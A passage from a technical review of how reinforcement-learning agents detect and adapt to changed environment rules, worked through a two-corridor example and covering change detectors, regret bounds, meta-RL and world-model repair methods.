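The timing of the change also favoured the detector. NSD-RL works in blocks of 20 iterations and compares each iteration in the second half with its counterpart in the first. The change always began at the start of a second half, so all ten tests in that block compared old rules with new ones. If an abrupt change came at the start of a block, both halves would contain only the new rules, and the detector would probably miss it. Overlapping the blocks would reduce this problem, but the tests would no longer be independent.

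Importance sampling becomes unreliable when two policies differ too much, so Canonaco and colleagues also kept successive policies similar by sharply reducing the learning rate while the detector ran. In one of their checks with very different policies, the test's false positive rate fell to zero, probably because the test had lost almost all power to detect anything. NSD-RL therefore suits a policy that is being fine-tuned better than one that is learning quickly. Like other reward monitors, it misses changes that don't affect the agent's score.

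### Later detectors

No method has clearly replaced MBCD or NSD-RL, and later work has mostly pursued separate parts of the problem. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* describes R-BOCPD-UCRL2, a 2023 method by Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines that combines a restarting version of Bayesian change-point detection with a learning algorithm that favours uncertain options. It also cites a 2023 method by Wang, Shi and Wu that tests for changes in recorded data while limiting false positives, and a 2021 method by Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama that chooses which costly sensors to use. The 2021 method comes closest to solving the corridor agent's problem because it treats gathering evidence as a decision.

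*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) cites DARLING, a 2026 method that adds change detection to reinforcement learning and offers guarantees for nonstationary environments. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies several agents learning together, where each agent's learning can look like a rule change to the others.

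## Choosing between steady forgetting and restarting on an alarm

An agent that relies on an alarm keeps all its data until a detector signals a rule change, then discards the data and starts learning again. Alternatively, an agent can discount old data all the time, without deciding whether a rule has changed. It can do this with a sliding window, which keeps only the latest n observations; with decay, which reduces an observation's weight as it ages; or with restarts on a fixed schedule.

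### How long to remember

Suppose the corridor agent estimates the success rate in A from its last n moves there. At a true rate of 0.9, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/n), which is 0.067 for 20 moves and 0.021 for 200.

The longer window is more precise but slower to respond. When k of the n moves in a window come from after change 1, the estimate averages 0.9 − 0.4k/n. This average falls to 0.6, the point where B becomes the better corridor, after 15 moves with the short window and 150 with the long one. Staying in A wastes one move in six, so the delay wastes 2.5 moves with the short window and 25 with the long one.

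The short window does badly when a change is small. If the success rate falls to 0.7, A is still the better corridor, but at any given moment the 20-move window has an 11% chance of estimating the rate at below 60%, compared with under 0.1% for the 200-move window. Decay involves the same trade-off. Multiplying every old weight by 0.905 with each new move gives the same standard error as the 20-move window, and the estimate crosses 60% after about 14 moves.

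The CUSUM detector also took about 14 moves to detect change 1, but between alarms its agent can average over thousands of moves. However, if a change is too small to trigger the alarm, old and new data stay mixed indefinitely.

### Dynamic regret and two measures of change

To compare the designs over many changes, researchers use dynamic regret, the total reward lost relative to an agent that always follows the best policy for the rules then in force:

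dynamic regret = Σₜ (fₜ* − fₜ(πₜ)).

Here fₜ(π) is the expected return of policy π in round t, πₜ is the agent's policy, and fₜ* is the best return any policy could get. A round can be a whole episode, such as one trip. Ordinary regret compares the agent with one fixed policy, but the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a changing world may have no single best policy. An agent that always uses A has a dynamic regret of 3.3 moves per trip after change 1 and 2.2 after change 2.

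Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, measure the amount of change in two ways. L is the number of segments with constant rules, which is the number of changes plus one. The variation budget, Δ, adds up the changes from each round to the next, each measured by the largest shift in any policy's return. Change 1 contributes 8.9 to Δ, because the average trip through A goes from 11.1 moves to 20. If the success rate slid to 0.5 over 400 trips instead, Δ would still be 8.9 but L would be 401, so L is better suited to sudden switches and Δ to drift.

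### What a well-timed restart saves

In a fixed environment, a good learner's regret typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Suppose it is exactly √n after n rounds, and no single round can cost more than 1. If the agent knows when the rules change and restarts each time, its regret over L segments of lengths n₁, …, n_L is

√n₁ + … + √n_L ≤ √(LT),

where T is the total number of rounds. The two sides are equal when the segments have equal lengths, since L × √(T/L) = √(LT). Over 10,000 rounds, the regret is 100 with one segment, 200 with four equal segments and 1,000 with a hundred.

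An agent that doesn't know the change points could restart every w rounds. It then loses (T/w) × √w = T/√w to learning, plus up to w for each change, which can spoil the rest of its block. With three changes in 10,000 rounds, the total loss is at most 10,000/√w + 3w. This bound is smallest at w ≈ 141, where it is about 1,265, compared with 200 for an agent that knows the change points. With three changes in a million rounds, the corresponding figures are about 27,000 and 2,000.

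In general, the best schedule gives a regret bound proportional to L^(1/3)T^(2/3). Wei and Luo report that earlier methods with a fixed window, discount factor or restart period do no better, even when L is known. An alarm is appealing because it can keep regret near √(LT) if it fires soon after each change and rarely at other times. The bounds for schedules are worst-case guarantees, so the gap may be smaller in an ordinary run.

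### Known limits for Markov decision processes

A lower bound on regret means that every algorithm has at least that much regret in some environment. An upper bound is a guarantee that a particular algorithm's regret won't exceed that amount. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | What the upper bound assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt changes, finite states | √(SAH³NT) | √(SAH³NT) | Random actions can reach every state; changes are far apart |
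| Abrupt changes, linear model | d√(H³NT) | d√(H³NT) | Random actions often reach enough informative states; changes are far apart |
| Variation budget, finite states | (SAΔ)^(1/3)H^(2/3)T^(2/3) | (SAΔ)^(1/3)HT^(2/3) | The designer knows Δ |

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps per episode, N is the number of changes, and d is the number of features in the linear model. T is the number of episodes in the first two rows and the number of steps in the third.

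The bounds for abrupt changes come from *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026). Both bounds in the third row come from *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020), which conjectures that the lower bound can be raised. The upper bound appears here as Wei and Luo restate it.

The T^(2/3) rate follows from an argument that *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) uses for linear bandits. An adversary splits the T rounds into blocks of h rounds and sets a new problem in each. It makes the options differ by about 1/√h, so the agent can barely tell them apart before the block ends. Each block then adds about √h to the regret, for a total of T/√h. The changes use up about (T/h) × (1/√h) of the variation budget Δ, so the smallest h the budget allows is about (T/Δ)^(2/3), and the total regret is Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). With a million rounds and Δ = 1, that means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds,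 each adding about 100 to the regret.

Restarting on an alarm can work even when the rules drift gradually. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* compared its detector-based method, DAL, with WeightUCB, which gives recent data more weight, in three kinds of bandit whose parameters wandered at random. At the slowest drift, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times DAL's in one kind and 3.4 times in another. As the drift got faster, WeightUCB overtook DAL in two of the three. When drift is slow, the parameters barely change while a learner gathers its recent data, so keeping that data does little harm. WeightUCB had one advantage in the comparison, because it was given the true amount of variation in each run.

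### MASTER: detecting change without knowing how much to expect

Many of these methods need to know L or Δ in advance, which a designer rarely does. Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, needs neither. It wraps around an existing learner that reports an optimistic estimate, gₜ, of the best reward currently available. In a fixed environment, gₜ should be at least as high as the true best reward, and the rewards the learner actually receives, Rₜ, should approach it at a known rate. Regret then splits into two parts:

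Σ(fₜ* − Rₜ) = Σ(fₜ* − gₜ) + Σ(gₜ − Rₜ).

The agent can observe the second part, which grows when rewards fall short of the estimate, as they would after change 1. The first part grows when a neglected option becomes the best one, as in change 2, but the agent can't observe this part because it doesn't know fₜ*.

MASTER handles both cases as follows:

1. It works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. One copy of the learner covers the whole block.
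2. It divides a block of 2ⁿ rounds into slots of every shorter length 2ᵐ, and randomly assigns fresh copies of the learner to some of them. If the learner's average regret shrinks as 1/√t, each slot gets a copy with probability √(2ᵐ/2ⁿ). In a block of 1,024 rounds, a 64-round slot has a 1 in 4 chance, so about four of the 16 slots get one.
3. The copy with the shortest slot acts, and the others pause. A fresh copy has no old estimates, so it tries neglected options again.
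4. Test 1 fires if a copy's average reward is well above the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. Test 2 fires if rewards since the start of the block are too far below the estimates. If either test fires, MASTER restarts from a block of one round.

Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, runs copies of a base learning algorithm for different lengths of time and restarts when it detects a change. Short copies catch large changes quickly, and longer copies can detect smaller ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Wei and Luo bound the regret by the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, where T is the number of rounds, L is the number of changes and Δ is their total size. For tasks that never reset, the bound has an extra T^(3/4) term unless MASTER is given how long it can take to travel between states.

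### The criticism of MASTER

The omitted constants turn out to matter a great deal. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, point out that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test's statistic can exceed 1. Test 1's threshold is at least

54(log₂ T + 1) ln(T)/√T.

At T = 100,000 this is about 35, so the test can't fire however drastically the rules change. They prove that T must be at least 1.24 billion before the detector can work, but that figure comes from Test 1. Test 2's threshold is a third as high, so by the same arithmetic it could fire from about 80 million rounds, still far beyond most uses. They also calculate that MASTER's regret bound exceeds T, the most an agent could lose, until T passes 4 × 10¹⁴.

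In experiments on bandits with five options and 100,000 rounds, MASTER declared no changes in any setting, averaged over 4,000 runs. With ten evenly spaced changes of moderate size, GLRklUCB, which uses a generalized likelihood ratio detector, declared 8.3 on average. In that kind of problem, MASTER performed much like a learner that restarted at random in 5% of rounds. A designer could lower MASTER's thresholds, but would then lose the guarantee that justified using it.

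The 2024 criticism didn't overturn the theorem, but in 2026 Gerogiannis and colleagues reported an error in its proof. At the start of a block, MASTER randomly chooses which slots get fresh copies. One step in the proof conditions on the block still running but uses the original probabilities of those assignments. A block ends early if a test fires, and whether a test fires depends on which copies have run, so knowing that the block is still running changes the probabilities. Gerogiannis and colleagues say that removing this condition doesn't repair the step and that they know of no fix.

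The objection about probabilities looks sound, but the bound could still be true even if its proof is faulty. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* repeats the claim, but it comes from largely the same group, which also develops competing methods. Wei and Luo don't appear to have published a reply to either criticism.

### Paying to check neglected options

An agent that stays in A gets no evidence of change 2, so with either design it has to enter B from time to time. Steady forgetting can cause these visits as a side effect. Once the last visit to B drops out of the window, the agent has no estimate for B, and will try it again if it favours uncertain options. An agent that waits for an alarm keeps its old estimate of B, so it needs scheduled visits to check it.

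Suppose B gets shorter after 2,000 trips and the agent tests B once every m trips. Each test before the change takes 5.6 extra moves. After the change, the agent makes m/2 trips on average before its next test and wastes 2.2 moves on each of them.

| Trips between checks | Cost of checks | Loss before discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,111 moves | 11 moves | 1,122 moves |
| 100 | 111 moves | 111 moves | 222 moves |
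| 1,000 | 11 moves | 1,111 moves | 1,122 moves |

If the change comes after M trips, the best interval between checks is √(5M) trips, which is 100 here. An agent that never checks loses more than 222 moves within about 100 trips of the change. If B never shortens, checking every 100 trips lengthens the average trip by only 0.5%. One test is enough to detect the change because the agent sees B end after 8 cells. A change in B's success rate would take several tests to detect, so the delay would be longer.

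*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) builds such checks into a bandit algorithm. The agent periodically tries every option, passes the results to a detector, and restarts the learner if the detector fires. DAL extends this to problems where trying a few actions gives information about all of them. For example, if an agent picks three of 12 items at a time and sees how each one does, it can check all 12 in four picks. In theory, the checks add regret that grows no faster than √(LT).

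DAL's schedule has a practical weakness similar to MASTER's. It repeats its checks of the K actions every 2√(KT/k) × (ln T)² rounds, where T is the total number of rounds and k − 1 is the number of restarts so far. For ten actions and 50,000 rounds, the first interval is about 166,000 rounds, which is longer than the whole run, so the agent makes ten forced tries at the start and no more until it restarts. In experiments with a finite set of actions, DAL's detector also used the learner's ordinary observations, which probably accounted for most of its detections.

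Ordinary observations may not be enough to detect a change like change 2. In one of the 2024 bandit problems, the worst of the five options became the best at each change and the others stayed the same. Each run had about ten changes, but three detector-based methods declared only 1.3 to 3.8 on average. They declared 8.2 to 9.2 in a problem where a random set of options changed. The shifts were also much smaller in the first problem, so too few visits to the worst option isn't the only possible explanation for the low counts.

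In a Markov decision process, an agent may have to pass through many states to check whether the rules have changed. DARLING occasionally has the agent act at random for an episode, and uses the data from those episodes only to detect changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues report that it earned more reward than every method they compared it with, including MASTER, across ten test environments with 50,000 episodes each, although most of the tests violated the assumptions behind its guarantee. However, random actions explore a corridor slowly. An agent that steps forward or back at random, with a wall behind it, needs 70 to 80 moves on average to get 8 cells in, while one that heads straight there needs 8.9.

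## Inferring which rules now hold from recent experience

An agent that has already learned several sets of rules only has to identify which set now applies. It can do this without changing its weights, by tracking what its recent experience implies about the rules. An agent that restarts after every alarm has to learn the new rules from scratch, even if it has trained under them before.

The hidden context, c, determines which rules are in force. The transition function becomes P(s′ | s, a, c), and the reward function also depends on c. The agent never sees c, but every outcome is evidence about it. The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible contexts. Ghosh and colleagues described an agent with this uncertainty in a new but unchanging environment. When the rules can change, c can also switch while the agent is acting.

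### The belief update in the corridor

Suppose the corridor agent knows two contexts, the original rules and change 1, and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that change 1 has just taken effect. After each move in A, it applies Bayes' rule:

new odds of change 1 = old odds × P(outcome | change 1) / P(outcome | original rules).

The odds start at about 0.001. A failed move multiplies them by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a successful one by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, so it takes nearly three successes to cancel one failure. Four failures in a row raise the odds to about 0.6, and a fifth raises them to 3.1, a probability of 76%.

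CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these ratios and signals a change when the sum reaches a threshold, but here the agent can use its belief directly to choose a corridor. For a single trip, A remains the better choice until the probability of change 1 reaches 62.5%, or odds of 1.67, so the agent should choose A after four failures and switch to B after five.

The agent should be more willing to try A when more trips remain, because only a trip through A reveals A's rules. Suppose ten trips remain and one trip through A would show whether change 1 holds. Trying A takes 3.3 extra moves if change 1 holds, but saves 5.6 moves on each of the ten trips if it doesn't. The agent should then try A first unless the odds of change 1 are above 16.7 to 1, a probability of 94%.

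A policy that makes this trade-off perfectly is called Bayes-optimal. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) note in *VariBAD* that such a policy explores only as far as doing so raises its expected return in the time available, and that computing it exactly is intractable for all but the smallest problems. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate it.

### Networks that learn the update

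Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent over many related environments so that it learns how to adapt to a new one quickly. An early version is RL², by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*. It uses a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next:

1. Training draws an MDP at random and keeps it fixed for a trial of several episodes.
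2. At each step, the network receives the new state, its last action, the reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It updates its hidden state and picks an action.
3. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same trial and resets before the next trial.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the whole trial.

Because the agent is trained to maximize reward over the whole trial, exploring in the first episode is worthwhile if it helps in later ones. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state, a division that some neuroscientists also propose for the prefrontal cortex.

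Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed algorithms on bandit problems. With five options and 100 pulls, RL² earned 78.7 points and the Gittins index, a method based on the Bayes-optimal solution, earned 78.3. With 50 options and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when they trained it to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the training algorithm and not from a lack of memory.

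In small mazes with a hidden target, the average length of RL²'s successful paths fell from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second. Occasionally the agent forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs.

RL² has to learn inference and control together, and no part of its hidden state is labelled as a belief. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEARL, which separates inference from control. During training, an encoder learns to turn each transition into a bell curve over a hidden variable, z, and a policy learns to act well given z. In use, PEARL multiplies the curves from all the transitions so far into a single belief about z. It draws one value of z from that belief, acts for a whole episode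 as if that value were correct, and then updates the belief with the new transitions.

The separation lets the policy learn from past transitions stored in a replay buffer while the encoder trains on recent data. On six simulated locomotion tasks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer training steps than earlier methods. When Rakelly and colleagues replaced the belief with a single best guess, the agent failed on a navigation task that gave a reward only near the goal, because it no longer had different hypotheses to test.

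Acting on one sampled hypothesis at a time can still be wasteful. At odds of 3.1 to 1, a corridor agent that did this would choose B on 76% of its trips and learn nothing about A from those trips.

VariBAD gives the policy the whole belief instead of a sample from it. A recurrent encoder reads the history and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over a hidden variable, m. A decoder, used only in training, predicts the whole trial's states and rewards from m, including future ones, so the encoder learns to make inferences about states the agent hasn't reached. After training, the encoder updates the belief at every step, and the policy acts on the current state and that belief.

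In a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD searched the remaining cells systematically. From the third episode onwards, it matched an agent that knew the goal, while sampling one hypothesis at a time took six episodes. On four simulated locomotion tasks, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, and PEARL started to do well in the third.

More recent work has added planning. *VariBASed* (2026) points out that a 2025 extension of VariBAD planned ahead without updating the belief along the imagined path. In the corridor, such a planner would assign no value to trying A for information, because its belief would not change during the imagined trips.

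### When the context switches partway through

All three methods train with one context per trial, which can make them slow to respond to a switch. An agent that assumes the context will last keeps averaging over evidence from rules that no longer apply, much like CUSUM without its floor at zero. If the corridor agent starts with even odds and makes 100 typical moves in A under the original rules, it needs about 72 more moves after change 1 to return to even odds.

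To fix this, the agent can allow for a chance H that change 1 takes effect before any given move. Before each update, it replaces the odds with

(odds + H) / (1 − H).

If the chance of a rule change on each move is H = 1/1000, the odds that the rules have changed never fall below about 1 in 800, even after an endless run of successes. After a change, the agent therefore needs only about 13 moves to reach even odds, however long the old rules lasted.

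A trained network has no explicit H, but it learns an implicit one from how often the context switches during training. If the context never switches within a trial, the best network holds on to its conclusions. If switches are too common in training, the network will react to noise. For example, with H = 1/10, two failures in a row would be enough to send the corridor agent to B, even though two in a row occur about once every 110 moves under the original rules.

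VariBAD relies on the context staying fixed. Zintgraf and colleagues state this and contrast VariBAD with methods that track a changing hidden state. PEARL's encoder ignores the order of transitions, which is fine for a fixed MDP. After a switch, though, it produces the same belief whether the last ten failures were clustered or scattered across the whole history. A designer could feed PEARL only recent transitions, but the policy would still commit to one hypothesis for a whole episode.

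How much this affects a recurrent network has to be measured, since the network may forget old evidence anyway. For example, OpenAI's Rubik's cube policy handled resampled physics parameters partway through a run better than a newly broken joint.

### Rapid motor adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, built a method for a four-legged robot that has to respond to new ground before it falls. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) avoids stale history by using a very short memory, and it trains in simulation in two phases:

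1. The policy trains with access to 17 numbers that describe the conditions, such as friction, payload and motor strength. An encoder compresses them into eight numbers, z, and learns together with the policy.
2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the robot's last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. Its training data come from runs in which the policy acts on the module's own imperfect estimates.

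The real robot cannot access the 17 numbers. The policy chooses actions 100 times a second, and the adaptation module updates z 10 times a second. A slippery patch shows up as a difference between the movement the robot commanded and the movement it got.

The conditions also changed within an episode. In training, the simulator redrew them with a probability of 0.004 per step, or every 2.5 seconds on average. In the simulated tests, it redrew them about once a second, from slightly wider ranges. At that rate, there was roughly a 40% chance at any moment that the half-second window still contained data from before the latest change.

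| Method | What the policy knows about the conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The true z | 76.2% |
| RMA | An estimate of z | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization | Nothing | 62.4% |
| System identification | An estimate of the 17 numbers | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | Nothing, though trained to use z | 52.1% |

Giving the policy z raised success by about 14 points over domain randomization, and RMA achieved 11 of those points without being given z. Estimating the 17 physical quantities directly worked much worse. Many combinations of them call for the same response, so the robot doesn't need to identify the exact one. The last row shows that a policy that has learned to rely on an estimate can do worse without it than a policy that never had one.

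The real robot, with plastic over its feet, crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs. In one run that Kumar and colleagues plotted, parts of the estimate shifted when the robot started slipping and stayed shifted while the ground remained slippery, even after its gait had recovered. They made the comparison with the domain-randomized policy only in simulation, to avoid damaging the robot.

A half-second memory works for a robot because every step it takes provides evidence about the ground. The same design would work poorly for the corridor agent if the agent visited B only once every hundred trips, because it would forget each visit long before the next.

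### Adapting with a gradient step

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a 2017 method by Finn, Abbeel and Levine, adapts by changing the weights. It learns starting weights, θ, from which one or a few gradient steps on a small amount of new data give good performance:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(D; θ),

where D is the new data, L is the error on it, and α is the step size.

In the corridor, let θ be a single number, the predicted success rate in A, and let D be the last ten moves. If L is half the mean squared error, one step moves θ a fraction α of the way towards the success rate in those moves. When the original rules and change 1 are equally common in training, and α is learned too, the best values are θ = 0.7 and α ≈ 0.7. The prediction is then 84% after nine successes in ten moves and 56% after five, which is low enough that the agent goes to B. An ordinary model trained on the same data would also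 learn 70%, but would predict it under both sets of rules.

Standard MAML collects whole episodes before it adapts. In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues applied it to a dynamics model so that the model could adapt within an episode. During training, the model learns to use the last M steps to predict the next K. When deployed, the agent updates the model with a gradient step on the last M steps, plans with the adapted model and takes one action. It then resets the weights to θ and repeats the process, so data older than M steps no longer affects the model. They call this method GrBAL, and they also tested ReBAL, which uses a recurrent network instead of the gradient step.

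GrBAL was tested on simulated robots that had a joint or leg disabled in the middle of a run. It beat both an ordinary model and one that took the same kind of gradient step without having trained for it. The second comparison matters more because it shows that the benefit came from learning a good starting point, not just from continuing to learn. In two of the tests, GrBAL even beat a model trained on unlimited data from the test environment.

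On a real six-legged robot, GrBAL was clearly better than an ordinary model when the robot lost a leg, climbed a slope or pulled a load, none of which had happened in training. It was no better on the three surfaces used in training.

The paper reports that GrBAL used 1,000 times less data than model-free methods, but it also gives the amounts as 1.5 to 3 hours of experience against about two days, which is only 16 to 32 times less. GrBAL keeps no lasting record of what it has adapted to, which may help explain why MBCD, which stores a library of models, later outscored it.

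### Rules outside the training range

Suppose the success rate in A falls to 70%, which matches neither context the agent knows. A is still the better corridor, at 14.3 moves per trip. But the resulting mix of successes and failures fits change 1 slightly better than the original rules, so the odds of change 1 rise by about 7% per move on average. Eventually the agent becomes almost certain of change 1 and moves to B, where each trip takes 2.4 more moves. The probabilities it assigns to the contexts it knows must add up to one, so it can be confident in the closest context even when none is right.

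The agent could catch this by checking how well its favoured context predicts the data. In 100 moves, about 30 would fail, compared with predictions of about 50 under change 1 and about 10 under the original rules. Both predictions are at least four standard deviations off. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest a similar check for VariBAD, using the errors of the decoder that VariBAD normally switches off.

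In the same case, the MAML example predicts exactly 70% on average and stays in A. At a true rate of 20%, it predicts 35%, which is too high but closer than the 50% of change 1. A belief spread over every possible success rate would also cope, so this doesn't show that gradient steps are better than beliefs. The mistake was assuming there were only two contexts. But gradient steps do have the advantage of still reducing the error on recent data when the designer didn't foresee the new rules.

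A neural network may not even settle on the nearest known context. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that, outside the training distribution, the encoder will infer the wrong belief and the policy won't have learned how to act on a belief unlike those it trained with. They suggest that both may then need more training. Similar problems may partly explain why the RL²-style agent came last in Pan's cellular-automaton tests, although it hadn't learned the trained rules well either.

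### In-context reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments above date from 2016 to 2021 and use small networks. The newer form of the idea is in-context reinforcement learning, in which a large sequence model, usually a transformer, reads a record of past interaction as part of its input and adapts with fixed weights. Run and Ding write the policy as π_θ(a | o, C), where o is the current observation and C is the context, meaning whatever history, demonstrations or summaries fit in the input. (This is a different use of the word from the hidden context.)

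Algorithm distillation is one way to train such a model. The designer records the complete learning histories of ordinary reinforcement learning agents and trains the model to imitate them, so the model learns to improve over time as those agents did. Other systems keep experience in a database and retrieve the records that look most useful for the current decision.

After a rule change, retrieval can easily go wrong. If the system looks for similar situations with high returns, the corridor agent will find its fastest trips through A, all from before change 1. Run and Ding therefore judge each record, cᵢ, by its effect on the present decision:

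νₜ(cᵢ) = E[Qₜ(s, a | C) − Qₜ(s, a | C without cᵢ)].

Suppose the agent chooses A instead of B because it has a record of a fast trip through A. Under the original rules, the record saves the agent 5.6 moves per trip. After change 1, it adds 3.3 moves per trip, and if the original rules return, it saves 5.6 again.

There is still little evidence that these models cope with changing rules. Run and Ding cite a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues on lifelong in-context learning and a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues on continual in-context learning as direct work on the problem. They add that theoretical guarantees usually assume a consistent history from a stable family of tasks, and that many evaluations test only new tasks or longer inputs. A model can do well on these evaluations without ignoring any of its history. If its training included no outdated records, a failure after a rule change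 may be due to its training rather than its size.

Run and Ding suggest giving a model the same observation with different histories and checking whether its choice changes in the right direction. For a rule change, the test is whether the model favours the evidence that is still valid when the history mixes old and new. In the corridor, a designer could show the model 100 moves with 90 successes followed by 20 moves with 10 failures, and then the same two blocks in reverse order. The model should choose B in the first case and A in the second. A model that makes the same choice both times isn't using the order of events, even if its average score is high.

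## Finding what changed and repairing the world model

An agent that can only choose among contexts it already knows cannot adapt to new rules, but an agent with a world model can revise that model. If only one rule has changed, most of the model is still right, and repairing the wrong part may take much less experience than relearning everything.

Suppose the corridor agent's model stores the length of each corridor and the success rate of moves in each. After change 1, only the success rate in A is wrong. Once the agent lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5, the model predicts 20 moves through A and 16.7 through B. The agent can then switch to B without a test trip, or practise the new route in the model before trying it.

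After a rule change, the agent must find the prediction that failed, revise it, and plan again. Finding the failed prediction is hard because the same failures can have several explanations. If the agent attributes them to its own motor and lowers the predicted success rate in both corridors, the model predicts 30 moves through B, so the agent stays in A. If it attributes them only to the cell where it first got stuck, the model predicts 12 moves through A, and the agent again stays there. An alarm such as the KL bound can't identify the right explanation.

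*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) illustrates the same sequence with a hypothetical robot that keeps dropping an object. Its sensors show that friction differs from its prediction, and the robot traces the error to smooth cylinders. It then corrects the friction value for those objects and adds a test squeeze before each grasp.

### WorldCloner

Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, built an agent called WorldCloner whose world model is a list of readable rules. Each rule has a set of conditions on the state, an action, and an effect. The conditions are intervals, such as "column 1 to 5, row 3", or sets of allowed values, such as "carrying the yellow key". WorldCloner works as follows:

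1. While the agent trains under the original rules, it checks every transition against its list. If a rule has the right action and effect but its intervals are too narrow, the agent widens them to include the new case. If a rule covers the case but predicts the wrong effect, the agent splits its interval around the exception. If no rule fits, it writes a new one that covers only that state.
2. Once the policy and the rules are good enough, the agent stops updating both.
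3. It raises an alarm if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if its predictions keep failing in the same state.
4. It then updates the rules by the same procedure as in step 1. Suppose the yellow key no longer opens the door. The old rule covered only the square in front of the door, so splitting it leaves nothing and the agent deletes it. A new rule states that using the yellow key there has no effect.
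5. The policy trains on a mix of 60% real experience and 40% experience simulated with the corrected rules. With more simulation than this, the agent didn't fully recover its score.

The rules store only the ends of each interval, so the agent can correct them without keeping old data. In an empty grid, the agent needed about 2,000 steps to learn rules that predicted almost perfectly.

The alarm is quick because these grids are deterministic, so an accurate rule never fails. In corridor A, where moves can fail even under the original rules, the alarm would go off falsely about once every ten trips. Balloch and colleagues describe how a rule could include several possible effects with different probabilities, but they didn't test this in a noisy environment.

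The experiments tested WorldCloner on three of the changes in NovGrid, using 8-by-8 grids. The baselines were PPO, which has no world model, and DreamerV2, which trains its policy entirely inside a neural world model. The table shows how many steps in the real environment each agent needed after the change to reach 95% of its final score, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
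|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner beat PPO every time, but it beat DreamerV2 only when the lava became safe. DreamerV2 kept taking the long route, and its world model kept predicting that lava was deadly, even after 2.5 million more steps. WorldCloner and PPO still varied their actions enough to step onto the lava occasionally, although both took more than 25,000 steps to respond.

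WorldCloner's main advantage over DreamerV2 was that it needed less computation. DreamerV2 needed over 200 times as many policy updates in the two changes that both agents handled. Compared with PPO, WorldCloner used fewer real steps because it replaced them with simulated ones. When the lava became safe, WorldCloner used about 138,000 real and simulated steps in total, almost the same as PPO's 139,000 real steps.

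These figures also show that repairing the model is only a small part of recovering from a change. WorldCloner can correct a rule after one observation, yet it needed nearly a million steps to recover after the key change. An agent that learns the yellow key fails still doesn't know that the blue key works, so it has to find that out by trying. Then it has to retrain its policy.

### Changed house rules in Monopoly

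An earlier system from the same research group, described in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021), handles a much larger set of rules. It represents Monopoly as two knowledge graphs, or networks of facts. One holds facts about the game, such as who owns a property and what it costs. The other holds if-then rules that predict how an action will change those facts. The agent treats any change to the rules, or to a fact that should never change, as a sign that the game is different.

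Another research team altered the game without disclosing the changes. The agent detected 73.8% of them, each in a single step, and raised no false alarms. Some of the changes it missed may have been harmless, since its win rate didn't always fall.

The evidence on adaptation is weaker. When Peng and colleagues raised the price of some properties to $1,499 or cut their rent to zero, the agents' win rate fell from about 48% to 25%. An agent that received the graph of facts as an extra input recovered faster than one without it. But both retrained on the altered game, and the test left out the graph of rules. The result therefore shows only the value of a better input. Peng and colleagues also proposed having agents practise in a repaired model, but didn't test it. The rules learned from 200 turns predicted the next state much better than random guesses did, but never with consistent accuracy.

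The method also needs a lot of hand-built structure. Someone has to choose the types of facts, decide which ones should stay fixed, extract them from the game, and define how wrong a prediction is. Peng and colleagues count a wrong owner as one error, score houses by the difference in number, and score unbounded quantities by relative error. They combine these errors into a distance and search for better rules only when it reaches 4, a threshold they tuned, so a prediction that got 15 yes-or-no facts wrong would not trigger a search.

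### Rules that a language model writes

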